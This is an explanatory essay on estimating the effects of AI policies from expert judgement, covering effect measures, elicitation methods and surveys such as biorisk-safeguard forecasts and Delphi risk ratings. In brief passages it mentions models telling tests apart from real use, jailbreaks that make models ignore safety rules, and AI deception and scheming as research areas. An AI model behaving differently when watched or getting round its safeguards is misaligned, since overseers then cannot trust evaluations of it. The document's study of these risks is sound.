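# Estimating policy effects from expert judgement: methods, known biases and sensitivity testing

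## What is an effect size, and why ask experts for one?

Estimating a policy's effect from expert judgement means asking experts how much the policy would change some outcome, and using their answers in place of a measurement. Governments and research funders need estimates of effects whenever they compare how much good different options would do for their cost. In medicine, these estimates usually come from trials. For policies on artificial intelligence (AI), there is often no study to use, so analysts ask experts. This is called expert elicitation when it follows a planned procedure and the experts state how unsure they are. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, describes the results as an addition to other evidence for public policy.

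### An effect is a comparison

An effect size is how much an intervention changes an outcome, compared with what would have happened without it. A before-and-after difference can also include changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose losses to phone scams fall by 10% in the year after a ban on AI-voice robocalls, but would have fallen by 6% without the ban because phone companies improved their filters. If losses were 100 the year before, the ban reduced them from 94 to 90, so its effect is a reduction of 4 points.

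Nobody can observe the same country in the same year both with and without a policy. A randomised controlled trial (RCT) gets around this by randomly assigning people to two groups and using one to estimate what would have happened to the other. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's medical reviews, defines effect measures as comparisons of outcomes between two such groups. Studies can only estimate the true effect, according to the chapter.

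The same effect can look large or small depending on how you express it. For example, a hypothetical safety rule might lower a company's yearly risk of a serious accident from 2% to 1.5%. The 2% is the baseline, the risk without the rule.

| Form | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction | 2% − 1.5% | 0.5 percentage points |
| Relative reduction | 0.5 ÷ 2 | 25% of the baseline risk |
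| Number needed to treat | 1 ÷ 0.005 | 1 case avoided per 200 companies |

These are the standard definitions in clinical research, and *Terms used in therapeutics* gives the same formulas. Problems arise when an effect size is applied outside the setting it came from. As Higgins and colleagues point out, a 25% relative reduction could mean a fall from 80% to 60% or from 4% to 3%. Percentage-point reductions can also mislead, since applying a 10-point reduction from one population to another with a baseline risk of 7% gives a predicted risk of minus 3%. If the invented rule keeps its 25% relative reduction among companies with a baseline risk of 0.2%, regulators must cover 2,000 of them to avoid one accident, not 200.

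The relative effect also depends on which event the analyst counts. The same rule that cuts the chance of an accident by 25% raises the chance of a year without one from 98% to 98.5%, a relative gain of about half of one percent.

Many outcomes are scores or amounts, not events. To compare effects across studies that used different scales, researchers divide the difference between the two group averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the outcome is. If a programme raises an average test score from 500 to 510, and the SD is 100, the effect is 0.1 SD. With bell-shaped scores, that would lift a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. The effect size also depends on how varied the group is. Among pupils selected to be alike, the SD might be 50, and the same ten points would then count as 0.2 SD. To use such an effect in a calculation about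 money or accidents, a modeller first has to convert it back into those units.

In the social sciences, "effect size" often means only a difference measured in standard deviations, which is why Higgins and colleagues advise medical reviewers to avoid the term. Policy modellers need the broader meaning because most of the outcomes they model are risks and losses.

### Where the number enters a model

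A simple model of a policy that prevents harm has four factors:

**expected benefit = baseline risk × relative reduction × compliance × loss avoided**

Suppose the yearly risk of some AI-enabled attack is 2%, a security rule removes 25% of that risk where companies follow it, 80% of companies do, and the attack would cost $10 billion. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.8 × $10 billion, or $40 million a year. Because the factors are multiplied, an error in any one of them changes the answer by the same proportion. If the rule removed 5% of the risk instead of 25%, the benefit would be $8 million; if it removed 50%, the benefit would be $80 million. Past incidents may help estimate the baseline risk and the loss, but the relative reduction from the rule usually has the least evidence behind it.

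Compliance is easy to get wrong. Higgins and colleagues distinguish the effect of assigning people to an intervention from the effect of their adhering to it. If the 25% came from a study that averaged over everyone subject to the rule, including those who ignored it, then the figure already accounts for non-compliance, and multiplying by 0.8 counts it twice. The correct benefit would be $50 million. The formula also works only if compliance means the share of the *risk* that the rule reaches. If the 20% of companies that ignore the rule account for half of the risk, the right factor is 0.5 and the benefit drops to $25 million.

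Published models of AI policy already include guessed effects. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automating policy analysis, has a table that multiplies a measure's estimated chance of adoption by a code for how effective its implementation would be (0.8 for high, 0.5 for medium, 0.2 for low). A ban on AI-voice robocalls scores 0.66 (0.82 × 0.8), anti-discrimination audits score 0.28 (0.55 × 0.5), and broad liability for AI harms scores 0.04. The codes are a reasonable way to fill a gap, but changing the audits' code from medium to high would raise their score to 0.44 without any new evidence about audits.

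### Why AI policy has so few measured effects

One reason to ask experts is that there has been little to measure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that most initiatives to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements. Rules that new have hardly any record of outcomes. Even an enacted law may not specify the intervention precisely. According to *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), regulation such as the EU's AI Act leaves open what counts as adequate risk mitigation, so two companies can comply with the same provision in quite different ways.

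Rare outcomes are a harder obstacle, because more time does not necessarily remove it. By the standard formula, an RCT would need nearly 11,000 companies in each group, each watched for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 2% to 1.5% at the usual 5% significance level. Only a few companies develop frontier AI models (the most capable ones). They also sell worldwide, so a rule in one state can change the product everywhere, and the places without the rule are then no longer a clean control group.

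Meanwhile, the technology changes during the evaluation. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A careful two-year trial of a safeguard might precisely estimate its effect on systems that nobody uses any more.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note that medicine has often been able to prioritise randomised trials. They argue that the science of AI is too immature for that, so they accept a wider range of evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

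### What a modeller can do without experts

An obvious way to estimate an effect size is by analogy with past cases. Bommasani and colleagues draw lessons from the early internet, tobacco and energy, and more briefly from pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts. They acknowledge that no two cases of technological change are ever entirely parallel. These differences matter more for estimating an effect size than for drawing a general lesson. A seat belt works by the same physics in every crash, whereas a fraudster who finds one AI tool blocked can switch to another. Deciding how much of the old effect carries over is itself an expert judgement.

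Partial experiments help more. A laboratory can test whether a safeguard stops novices from getting dangerous instructions out of a model, even if no one can test whether it prevents attacks. The experiment measures only one step in preventing an attack, so people must still judge the others. The result also may not hold outside the laboratory, since Bengio and colleagues note that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Researchers also simulate policies, sometimes with language models making the guesses instead of people.

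The remaining option is to leave the effect out because no data exist. In *All Models Are Wrong*, Sterman (2002) argues that this is less scientific and less accurate than estimating the value by one's best judgement. He quotes Jay Forrester, the founder of the simulation method known as system dynamics, who said that omitting a variable amounts to giving it an effect of zero, "probably the only value that is known to be wrong". Sterman's example is William Nordhaus's model of climate and the economy. Nordhaus listed the frictions that would make an emissions agreement more expensive, such as transaction costs and limits on permit sales, and called them important, but ran the simulations without them.

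Forrester's claim is a little too strong for policy. Some rules have no effect and others backfire, so zero is sometimes a reasonable guess. The mistake is to assume zero with complete certainty and without saying so. Modellers who refuse to use "made-up" parameters reasonably worry about false precision. Sterman answers that modellers must then test how much the results depend on the guesses.

In expert elicitation, experts evaluate and integrate existing knowledge but do not necessarily create new knowledge, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024). The agency considers elicitation a workable alternative when collecting more data is impractical, but Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warns against using it as a cheap substitute for the needed science. If thirty experts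 have all read the same two weak studies, consulting them all does not add to the evidence in those studies.

### Writing a belief as a distribution

An expert who answers "about 20%" hasn't said whether 40% would surprise them. To capture this, elicitors ask for a probability distribution, which describes how likely the expert thinks different values are. They usually collect it as a few quantiles. A quantile is a value with a stated share of the probability below it. For example, an expert whose 5% quantile is 3 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below 3.

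*Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health*, an EU assessment of the bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa*, shows the steps. A working group reviewed the evidence, and each member then judged the outer limits, the 1% and 99% quantiles. The group agreed on those before moving to the median, the value that the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and the 25% and 75% quantiles on either side of it. The group then fitted a smooth curve through the five agreed points and reviewed it. One reason to ask for the limits and the median separately is that people who give a whole interval at once may fix on a narrow set of possibilities. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) report this suggestion in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, but describe the support for advice of this sort as generally anecdotal.

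Suppose an expert gives these quantiles for the relative reduction from the security rule:

| Quantile | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction | 2% | 12% | 20% | 30% | 60% |

The expert sees a 50% chance that the true value lies between 12% and 30%, and a 1% chance that it exceeds 60%. The distribution stretches further above the median than below it, so its mean is higher than its median, and the benefit formula uses the mean. Spreading the probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles gives a mean of just under 24%. With the other factors unchanged, the benefit is about $38 million, compared with $32 million if the median were used.

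Multiplying means in this way is correct only if the uncertain factors are independent. If the expert believes the rule would work worst in the circumstances where attacks are most likely, the expected benefit is lower than the product of the means. Bojke and colleagues recommend that elicitors capture such links, for example by asking the expert to estimate one quantity assuming a particular value for the other.

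An expert can give a distribution for the effect of a policy no one has tried, because the distribution describes the expert's own uncertainty. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* makes the point that there is no true distribution that the expert could fail to know. The expert's distribution can still be a bad description if true values repeatedly fall outside the ranges that the expert was nearly certain would contain them.

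### Where formal elicitation came from

Formal methods of consulting experts predate concern with AI. *We're only in it for the knowledge?* identifies Delphi, in which experts answer questionnaires over several rounds, as one of the first. The demand for probabilities came largely from nuclear power. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probabilities and consequences of a major reactor accident (Wellock 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). Such accidents were too rare to estimate their frequency from past cases, so the study drew heavily on expert judgement to fill the gaps in its data.

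Critics of the early practice wanted rules for choosing and questioning the experts. Hora and Iman (1989) described a method, developed for a later reactor study, that included selecting experts for diversity of opinion and using techniques to reduce known biases. During the 1990s the European Commission and the US nuclear regulator ran a joint study of uncertainty in models of accident consequences. Cooke and Goossens (1999) drew on that study to write a general guide, *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*. Climate researchers took up elicitation in the same decade. It became close to routine in European food safety, where the *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires some expert judgement of probability in every assessment except standard ones with no unusual uncertainties.

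Much of the nuclear work estimated how often a pipe, a valve or an operator fails, and enough years of operating records can test such estimates. A policy's effect is harder to ask about because it compares outcomes with and without the policy, and only one of the two ever happens. Health care is the closer precedent, since models of treatments and public-health programmes need estimates of effects. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, a guide for public-health modellers, singles out intervention effects as a use for elicitation when data are lacking. Bojke and colleagues cite a review in which 23 of 25 company submissions to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, the body that appraises treatments for England's health service, relied on expert judgement. But when they reviewed 21 cost-effectiveness studies that had used elicitation,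 they found a mixture of methods and little sign that the analysts had considered the existing guidelines.

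## What have experts been asked about the effects of AI policies and research?

Several groups have surveyed experts on how to reduce the risks of AI, but only some asked questions whose answers give an effect size. If experts forecast a risk with and without a policy, a modeller can estimate the policy's effect by subtracting one forecast from the other. If they only rate how strongly they agree that the policy would help, the modeller still has to guess how much it would help.

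### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

One of the most specific estimates comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, both with no conditions and on the assumption that large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) had gained some specified ability.

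For the two scenarios in which AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the researchers also asked how safeguards would change the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes two sets of measures. AI companies would have to keep the inner workings of their most capable models private and defend them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

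| Condition | Experts' median forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards lower the forecast by 0.85 percentage points. That is 68% of the risk in the AI scenario (0.85 ÷ 1.25), or about 89% of the risk that AI added (0.85 ÷ 0.95). If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the safeguards would save an average of 850 lives a year in that scenario.

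A modeller who applies the 68% reduction to the unconditional risk of 0.3%, cutting it to about 0.1%, assumes that the safeguards prevent most epidemics even if AI never gains this ability. DNA screening might well prevent some of those epidemics, but the forecasts for the influenza scenario don't show how many.

The 89% has a different problem, because it is measured from the 0.3%, an unconditional forecast that already includes some chance that AI will have gained the ability by 2028. If an expert puts that chance at 10%, the cases where AI has the ability account for 0.125 percentage points of the 0.3%, and the average risk in all other cases is about 0.19%. Measured from 0.19%, the safeguards remove about 80% of the added risk.

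Both percentages also compare group medians, and the median forecast with safeguards may come from a different person than the median forecast without them. Three imaginary experts show how misleading this can be:

| Expert | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 20% |
| B | 1.25% | 1% | 20% |
| C | 5% | 0.1% | 98% |
| **Median** | **1.25%** | **0.4%** | **20%** |

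The group medians are the same as in the real study and imply a 68% reduction, yet two of the three experts expect only 20%. Comparing group medians can also understate the reduction. If A, B and C had instead forecast 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.4% with safeguards, the group medians would be unchanged, but the median expert's reduction would be 92%. Calculating each expert's reduction first and then taking the median avoids this error.

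The 0.85-point effect applies only if AI has gained the ability. If there were a 20% chance of that, the scenario would contribute 0.17 percentage points to the safeguards' overall effect, in addition to whatever they achieve in the other 80% of cases. Estimating the overall effect therefore also requires a probability for the scenario, and the experts were poor at predicting its timing. Most participants thought an LLM wouldn't match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030, but the researchers' test showed that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025. The experts' median forecast of epidemic risk if AI reached that level was 1.5%.

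An LLM can do well on a written test without enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues later found that most forecasters had overestimated how much LLMs would help novices in a laboratory trial (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

A single forecast of epidemic risk also hides the steps behind it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, separated the risk of an attack by one person or a very small group into six parameters:

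- the number of people with each level of scientific training
- the share of them who could make a virus
- the share whom the authorities or other defences would stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti drew on case studies, interviews and a forecasting survey, and used judgement to fill the gaps. Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI taught an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza, and also helped to plan attacks. The 90% range for the higher figure was 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6% after reviewing the work, so their estimates may not have been fully independent of it.

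These are effects of an AI capability. A policy would have to change one or more of the parameters. Stricter DNA screening, for instance, would raise the share of attackers who fail to get what they need, and an expert might find that increase easier to estimate than the overall change in epidemic risk. The result would still depend on the other guesses, including Righetti's estimate that about 3 in 100 million science and engineering graduates would try to make a virus in a given year.

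### A package of policies that nobody specified

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered far more risks but did not specify the policies. It reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the group's ratings and anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers.

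The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments would continue what they were already doing and add no further AI-specific measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks. The relative reductions are calculated from the published figures and are approximate because of rounding.

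| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall (percentage points) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 60% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% | 7 | 39% |

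It's unclear what policy these numbers describe. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they worried that something more specific, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor experts on a number whose practical meaning would be unclear even to specialists. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policy packages as a result. If one expert had mandatory audits in mind and another had limits on computing power, the average of their answers is not the effect of either. It would therefore be a mistake to use the 45% from this table for a particular bill.

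The comparison scenario, five years with no additional measures, was also not the most likely future, because some jurisdictions were already making safety practices compulsory. If some of the "pragmatic" measures were coming anyway, a new policy would add less than the table suggests.

The study's 10-point fall accurately describes what the experts expected on average, because the same experts rated both scenarios and the difference between the two averages therefore equals the average of their individual differences. The relative reductions are harder to interpret because experts who gave high probabilities to begin with have more influence on them.

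Expected severity fell for all 24 risks, and every fall was statistically significant. This is unsurprising when people rate a scenario with no new measures and then one with sensible measures. The experts agree on the direction of the effect, but its size is much less certain.

The biggest falls mostly came in the biggest risks. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce.
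- Work to reduce them may already be under way.
- Larger risks simply have more room to fall.

The study's design can't distinguish between these explanations. The last one is partly arithmetic. If mitigation removed 45% of every risk, a 20% risk would fall by 9 points and a 10% risk by 4.5. But this doesn't fit all of the results, because centralisation of power started slightly higher than competition but fell by 7 points, while competition fell by 10. One expert on the panel argued that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which technical measures alone can't easily reverse. The difference might also be noise, since the 95% confidence interval for centralisation of power under business as usual runs from 12.1% to 24.8%.

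A modeller can't add the reductions in risk together either, because the definitions of dangerous capabilities and weapons overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could fall under both, so a policy that prevented one bioweapon attack would appear to have reduced two risks.

Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask which mitigations would work. They suggest a separate Delphi study to rate individual measures on effectiveness and tractability.

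### Forecasts with and without a named policy

Another approach is to name the policy and ask about something that happens before the final harm. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, held a two-day workshop that used this approach. Its aim was to identify the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

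The organisers began with four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI had advanced, how many actors were leading, and how far companies and countries cooperated. Experts identified and ranked developments that would make each scenario more likely. The group then looked for US government policies and agreements between AI companies that could affect the roughly twenty most important developments. Finally, small teams of experts and professional forecasters made predictions about them.

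For policies on AI hardware, the teams forecast the chance that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. An actor counted if it had trained a model using computing power within a factor of ten of that used in the run that first produced transformative AI. The medians compared were 51% and 68%, a difference of 17 percentage points.

That is an effect on the number of competitors, and converting it into an effect on existential risk requires another guess. Suppose the risk were 10% with more than ten leading actors and 8% with fewer. If the policies affected risk only through the number of actors, they would change it by 0.17 × 2, or about a third of a percentage point. If the risks were 10% and 5%, the change would be 0.85 points. Metaculus noted that hardware policies have other important effects, so even a good answer to this question would leave some effects out.

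About 20 people took part, but an average of only five or six answered each question, so replacing one or two of them could have moved the median a long way. Metaculus described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience".

Such comparisons have a second problem, which adding forecasters would not solve. Governments might be more likely to restrict AI hardware if the race to build advanced AI were already crowded. The number of leading actors would then differ between the two cases even if the restrictions had no effect. Forecasters who account for this are answering the question correctly, but the difference between their answers is no longer the effect of the policy. The same concern applies when AI models make the conditional forecasts, as they now do in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*.

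### Agreement that a measure would work

Many policy surveys don't ask for probabilities. One influential type of question asks experts how far they agree that a measure would be effective. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts this type of question in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, while the EU was preparing guidance for companies on complying with its AI Act.

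They began with a literature review and asked 15 people at a conference to rate an early list of 37 measures. The final survey had 27, which experts rated against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The experts could also mark a measure as technically infeasible and choose a preferred combination of up to ten measures. The table gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks for some of the most popular measures.

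| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before releasing a model | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Filtering dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

The 91% is a share of experts and doesn't measure how much risk incident reporting would remove. Ranking measures by agreement can even give the opposite order to ranking them by effect. Suppose every expert thinks measure A would remove 5% of a risk and considers that effective. Half of them think measure B would remove 60%, and the other half think it would do nothing. A gets 100% agreement and B gets 50%, but the average expected reduction is 5% for A and 30% for B. If the two cost the same, a funder who can afford only one should probably choose B, unless the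 experts who doubt B have better reasons.

Experts also answered on the assumption that the measures would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. That makes sense for a survey about which rules to write, but it excludes several ways that policies fail. Anyone converting the answers into effect sizes would have to estimate compliance and enforcement separately.

The measures' effects also can't be added up. An independent audit may find the same flaw as the company's own risk assessment, so requiring both may do little more than requiring one. Asking experts to choose a combination, as Uuk and colleagues did, is closer to the decision a regulator faces, but it still doesn't show how much the tenth measure adds to the other nine.

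The survey is better suited to narrowing a long list. At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible, so a regulator could reasonably go on to ask about their size and cost. The experts also gave their answers in 2024, based on AI systems less capable than those now in use.

### Ratings of research areas

A research programme is harder to value than a rule because it can have an effect only if it succeeds and someone uses the results. In surveys of research priorities, experts often rate how important a problem is separately from how easy it would be to make progress on it.

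O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, did this for 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 took part. For each area that respondents felt able to judge, they rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

- **Importance:** solving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
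- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

They then multiplied the two average ratings to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25. These were the top five areas, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
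| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, awareness of the situation and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

A one-point change in a single rating could change the order. All three people who rated the top area's importance gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, its promise score would have dropped to 19.83 and it would have come third. O'Brien and colleagues excluded areas with two or fewer ratings on either question and advise readers to treat the results as directional.

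Multiplying the ratings also treats them as quantities with a true zero, which a 1-to-5 scale doesn't have. An area rated 5 for importance and 1 for tractability scores 5, ahead of an area rated 2 for both, which scores 4. If the scale ran from 0 to 4, the same answers would score 0 and 1, and the order would switch. A real quantity, such as what $10 million would achieve, can be zero, and spending the money then has no value however important the problem is.

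To estimate the effect of a grant, a funder would need to know what share of an area's problems $10 million would solve, and how much the risk would fall if all of them were solved. Suppose the answers are 5% and 10%, and partial progress brings a proportional benefit. The grant would then remove 0.5% of the risk. If the answers were 1% and 2%, it would remove 0.02%, or 25 times less. Depending on what they consider "significant", an expert could strongly agree with both of the survey's statements in either case.

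Areas are also hard to compare when different people rate them. The researchers first approached people who had been lead authors on important papers in each area, and encouraged respondents to rate only what they knew. This is a good way to find knowledgeable people, but people who chose to work on a problem probably think it matters more than most people do. With an average of about five ratings per area, one generous group could raise its own field several places in the ranking.

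The Delphi study hints at how much the choice of raters might matter. Experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, but each chose three top concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside experts' own fields may be more salient to them, or that the severity scale may not capture everything that worries them.

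In the research survey, eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability, including work on securing AI infrastructure and on understanding how models reason internally. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas need larger programmes that run for several years. Experts asked about spending $10 million over two years would therefore rate them as poor investments, even if $200 million over ten years would do a lot of good. Estimates of the effect of research depend on the amount of funding and the period it covers.

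### Values for grants and training programmes

Funders could instead ask experts to compare the value of specific grants directly. In one experiment, six researchers estimated the relative value of nine grants that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. Several years had passed, so the researchers had some information about what the grants had achieved, but they still had to guess what would have happened without them.

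The researchers compared grants using two methods. In the first, they used an app to compare grants in pairs, for example judging one to be worth two to five times as much as another. In the second, they built a tree of comparisons, comparing each grant with a reference grant of the same kind and then the reference grants with a year of work by a well-known AI safety researcher. Both methods produced 90% ranges.

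In many cases, the two ranges from the same person for the same grant did not overlap. Different knowledge or values might explain such a gap between two people, but here one person gave both answers within an hour or so. A funder who had used only one of the methods could not have told from the researchers' ranges how much the choice of method mattered.

The researchers then saw both sets of results, gave a new best guess, and discussed the grants for an hour. Their final ranges mostly agreed. On a scale where the nine grants together were worth about 100, one researcher's final range for a grant was 48 to 90 and another's was 0.1 to 1,000. The second range is so wide that it would overlap with almost any other, so the overlap is weak evidence that the two researchers agreed. The discussion may have helped people share what they knew or pushed them to conform, and there was no true value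 to check the answers against.

A more common approach is to build a model of how a programme works and guess the inputs. This is often done for field-building programmes, which aim to bring more people into a field of research. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) uses models built for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, to assess a prize competition, a workshop and a social event at a major machine learning conference. It measures the outcome in "quality-adjusted research years", meaning time spent on research, weighted by quality.

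A simplified example shows which numbers someone has to guess in such a calculation. Suppose two of a workshop's 100 participants go on to spend five years each on AI safety research, for a total of 10 research years. If one of them would have done so anyway, the workshop added only 5. If the other is ten times as productive as the average researcher, those 5 years equal 50 years of an average researcher's work. The organisers can count participants and costs, but they can't observe who would have entered the field without the workshop, and the value of a person's research may take decades to become clear.

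The quality weights can strongly affect the result. In a discussion of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which uses the same kind of model, one assumption was defended on the grounds that an average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations as an average PhD student. Citations are measurable, but they are only a rough guide to how much someone's work reduces risk. A reader checked the published code, found that every ability setting was one, and asked where the tenfold difference came from.

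Measuring programmes in research years lets a funder compare two that produce similar kinds of research without making the hardest guess, which is how much risk one year of research removes. That number affects both programmes equally, so it cancels out. To compare a workshop with a campaign for a new safety law, the funder needs to estimate both how much risk a research year removes and how much the law would remove.

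## What exactly should the expert be asked to estimate?

Experts who give different numbers may disagree about the facts, or they may have answered different questions. When Saeri and colleagues asked about "pragmatic mitigations", for example, each expert had to imagine what the mitigations were. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) note in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* that poorly specified questions can also contribute to bias. Someone who finds it hard to judge the probability of an event may instead judge how easily they can recall or imagine one.

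### The clarity test

Decision analysts say a question passes the clarity test if someone who knew the future perfectly could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will AI companies be safer in 2030?" fails because even complete knowledge of 2030 wouldn't settle what counts as safer. "How many full-time security staff will the five largest AI companies employ on 1 January 2030?" almost passes, but the person would still have to ask whether "largest" meant by revenue or by headcount.

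In its draft guidance on uncertainty, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) similarly asks for questions that would have a precise answer if enough information were available. Questions about policy effects need a slightly stronger test, in which the imaginary person knows what would happen both with and without the policy. The test separates ambiguity, which the elicitor can fix, from ignorance, which the expert has to express as a range.

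EFSA's *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014) includes a sample question that leaves little ambiguity. Experts estimate how contaminated a food that carries 100 units of bacteria per gram at the border will be when it reaches the end user. The end user is defined as the place of delivery after the food enters the EU, with no further processing or repackaging. The experts should consider one randomly selected journey, and their ranges should cover both the natural variation between journeys and their uncertainty about a typical one.

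That last instruction also matters for policies. An expert might be nearly certain that a rule would cut accidents by 20% on average, yet expect reductions of anywhere from 0% to 60% at individual companies. The expert's range should be very narrow if the question is about the average and very wide if it is about one company chosen at random. Bojke and colleagues warn that experts may mistakenly report this variation when the elicitor wants their uncertainty. A modeller usually needs the average to calculate a policy's total benefit.

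### Rewriting a vague question

"How much would audits reduce AI risk?" leaves almost everything open. Here is one way to fill in the details, using an invented law:

| Detail | Specification |
|---|---|
| Policy | A US law bars companies from releasing a covered AI model until an independent auditor has tested whether it helps with hacking, and the company has fixed every flaw that the auditor rates as serious |
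| Who must comply | Any company, American or foreign, that offers US customers a model costing over $100 million to train |
| Enforcement | A federal agency with 50 inspectors can fine companies up to 5% of yearly revenue |
| Dates | The law takes effect on 1 January 2028, and the outcome covers the calendar year 2029 |
| Outcome | The number of US hospitals that turn away all ambulances for at least 24 hours in a row because of a cyberattack |
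| Without the policy | No federal law requires audits, but companies may still commission them, and US states and other countries may pass their own laws |

The elicitor can then ask how many hospitals would turn away ambulances in 2029 with the law, and how many without it.

The outcome includes all cyberattacks, whether or not the attackers used an audited model. If it included only attacks using audited models, the law would look effective even if every attacker switched to a model that the law didn't cover. The last row matters just as much, because the law adds little if most of the companies would have commissioned similar audits anyway.

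Describing the enforcement agency also prompts the expert to allow for companies that break the law, so the modeller shouldn't then multiply the estimate by a compliance rate.

Making the question this precise means it covers only a small part of what people mean by AI risk. A modeller who also cares about fraud or bioweapons has to ask about those separately, or say that the estimate leaves them out. Assuming that audits would reduce every other harm by the same percentage would make the question vague again.

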